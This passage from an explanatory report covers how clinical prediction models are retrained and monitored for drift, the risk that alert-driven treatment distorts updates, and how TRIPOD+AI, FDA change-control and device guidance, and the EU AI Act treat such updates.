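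Monthly retraining therefore seems sufficient there, and computing time is no obstacle, since one retraining took about five minutes on four powerful processors. However, the comparison included only full retraining. Adjusting only the intercept each month might have removed much of the error with less risk. Weekly updates were possible because the outcome was known within hours. A model of one-year survival has to be trained on older data, since its outcomes take a year to observe.

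How often models are updated varies widely. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that QRISK's developers update it every year. The US score for allocating donor lungs, which prompted Schnellinger and colleagues' study, was introduced in 2005 and updated only twice in its first decade.

When staff act on an alert and treatment prevents the predicted event, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Retraining the model on such cases, or even just updating its intercept, can then lower its predictions and undo the benefit of the alerts. Before each update, staff should check who received an alert and what was done about it. They should also run the new version alongside the old one without showing its predictions to clinicians, because an update can make a model worse.

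### Reporting standards and US rules

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for papers about prediction models, so it does not bind hospitals. Researchers who follow it give the dates of their data, describe differences between the development and evaluation data, and report any updating and its results. It does not require a temporal split, so a paper can follow the whole checklist and still test on randomly mixed years, although readers should be able to tell. *Validation is not enough* also criticises such frameworks for offering little guidance on detecting and managing declines in performance once a model is in routine use.

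According to Debray and colleagues, the explanation of the original TRIPOD checklist advised against updating a model on new data before measuring how well the existing version performs on that data. This is a good rule for hospitals too, because without that measurement nobody can tell whether the update helped.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A significant change to a device can require a new submission, which would slow regular retraining. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025 version), offers an alternative in which the agency reviews planned changes in advance. The guidance recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

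Under the December 2024 version of the FDA guidance, companies should consider what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data, an observed drift or a fixed schedule. They should keep the test data away from the developers, compare the new model with earlier versions, and check that a gain in sensitivity does not lower specificity too much. The FDA also expects companies to monitor safety and performance as they make the changes. The guidance is not legally binding, and a company can propose a different approach.

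The FDA has been slower to define how devices should be monitored in use. A draft quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* advises manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after launch. In September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to detect and respond to changes over time (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists forthcoming frameworks for real-world performance among the agency's 2026 priorities.

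It is less clear which hospital models these rules cover. The FDA's current guidance on which software counts as a device is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. The CITI Program, a training organisation, lists time-critical alarms such as sepsis alerts among the software the FDA still treats as a device. The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically made time-critical software a device, but left it in at least one place.

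Models that hospitals build themselves often fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). A separate federal criterion for certified health-record software covers predictive tools supplied through that software, even when they are not devices, and the article argues against eliminating it. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a framework for models built and used in academic medical centres. He thinks the government should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

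### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a medical device with AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before it goes on the market. The provider must then design the system to perform consistently throughout its life, and collect and analyse data on its performance in use. If the system continues to learn after launch, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's outputs distort its future inputs. The provider does not need a new assessment for changes that it planned and that were assessed at the start, much as under an FDA change plan.

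The EU AI Act does not require testing a model on data from later years or using a particular measure of calibration. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its duties for high-risk systems to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as August 2028, so the start date is worth checking in the law's current text.

EU device law lets a hospital make software for its own patients without an outside assessment if it meets conditions such as showing that no suitable product is on the market. A model built this way therefore appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category for devices. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so a hospital that builds one could still have to meet the duties for high-risk systems.
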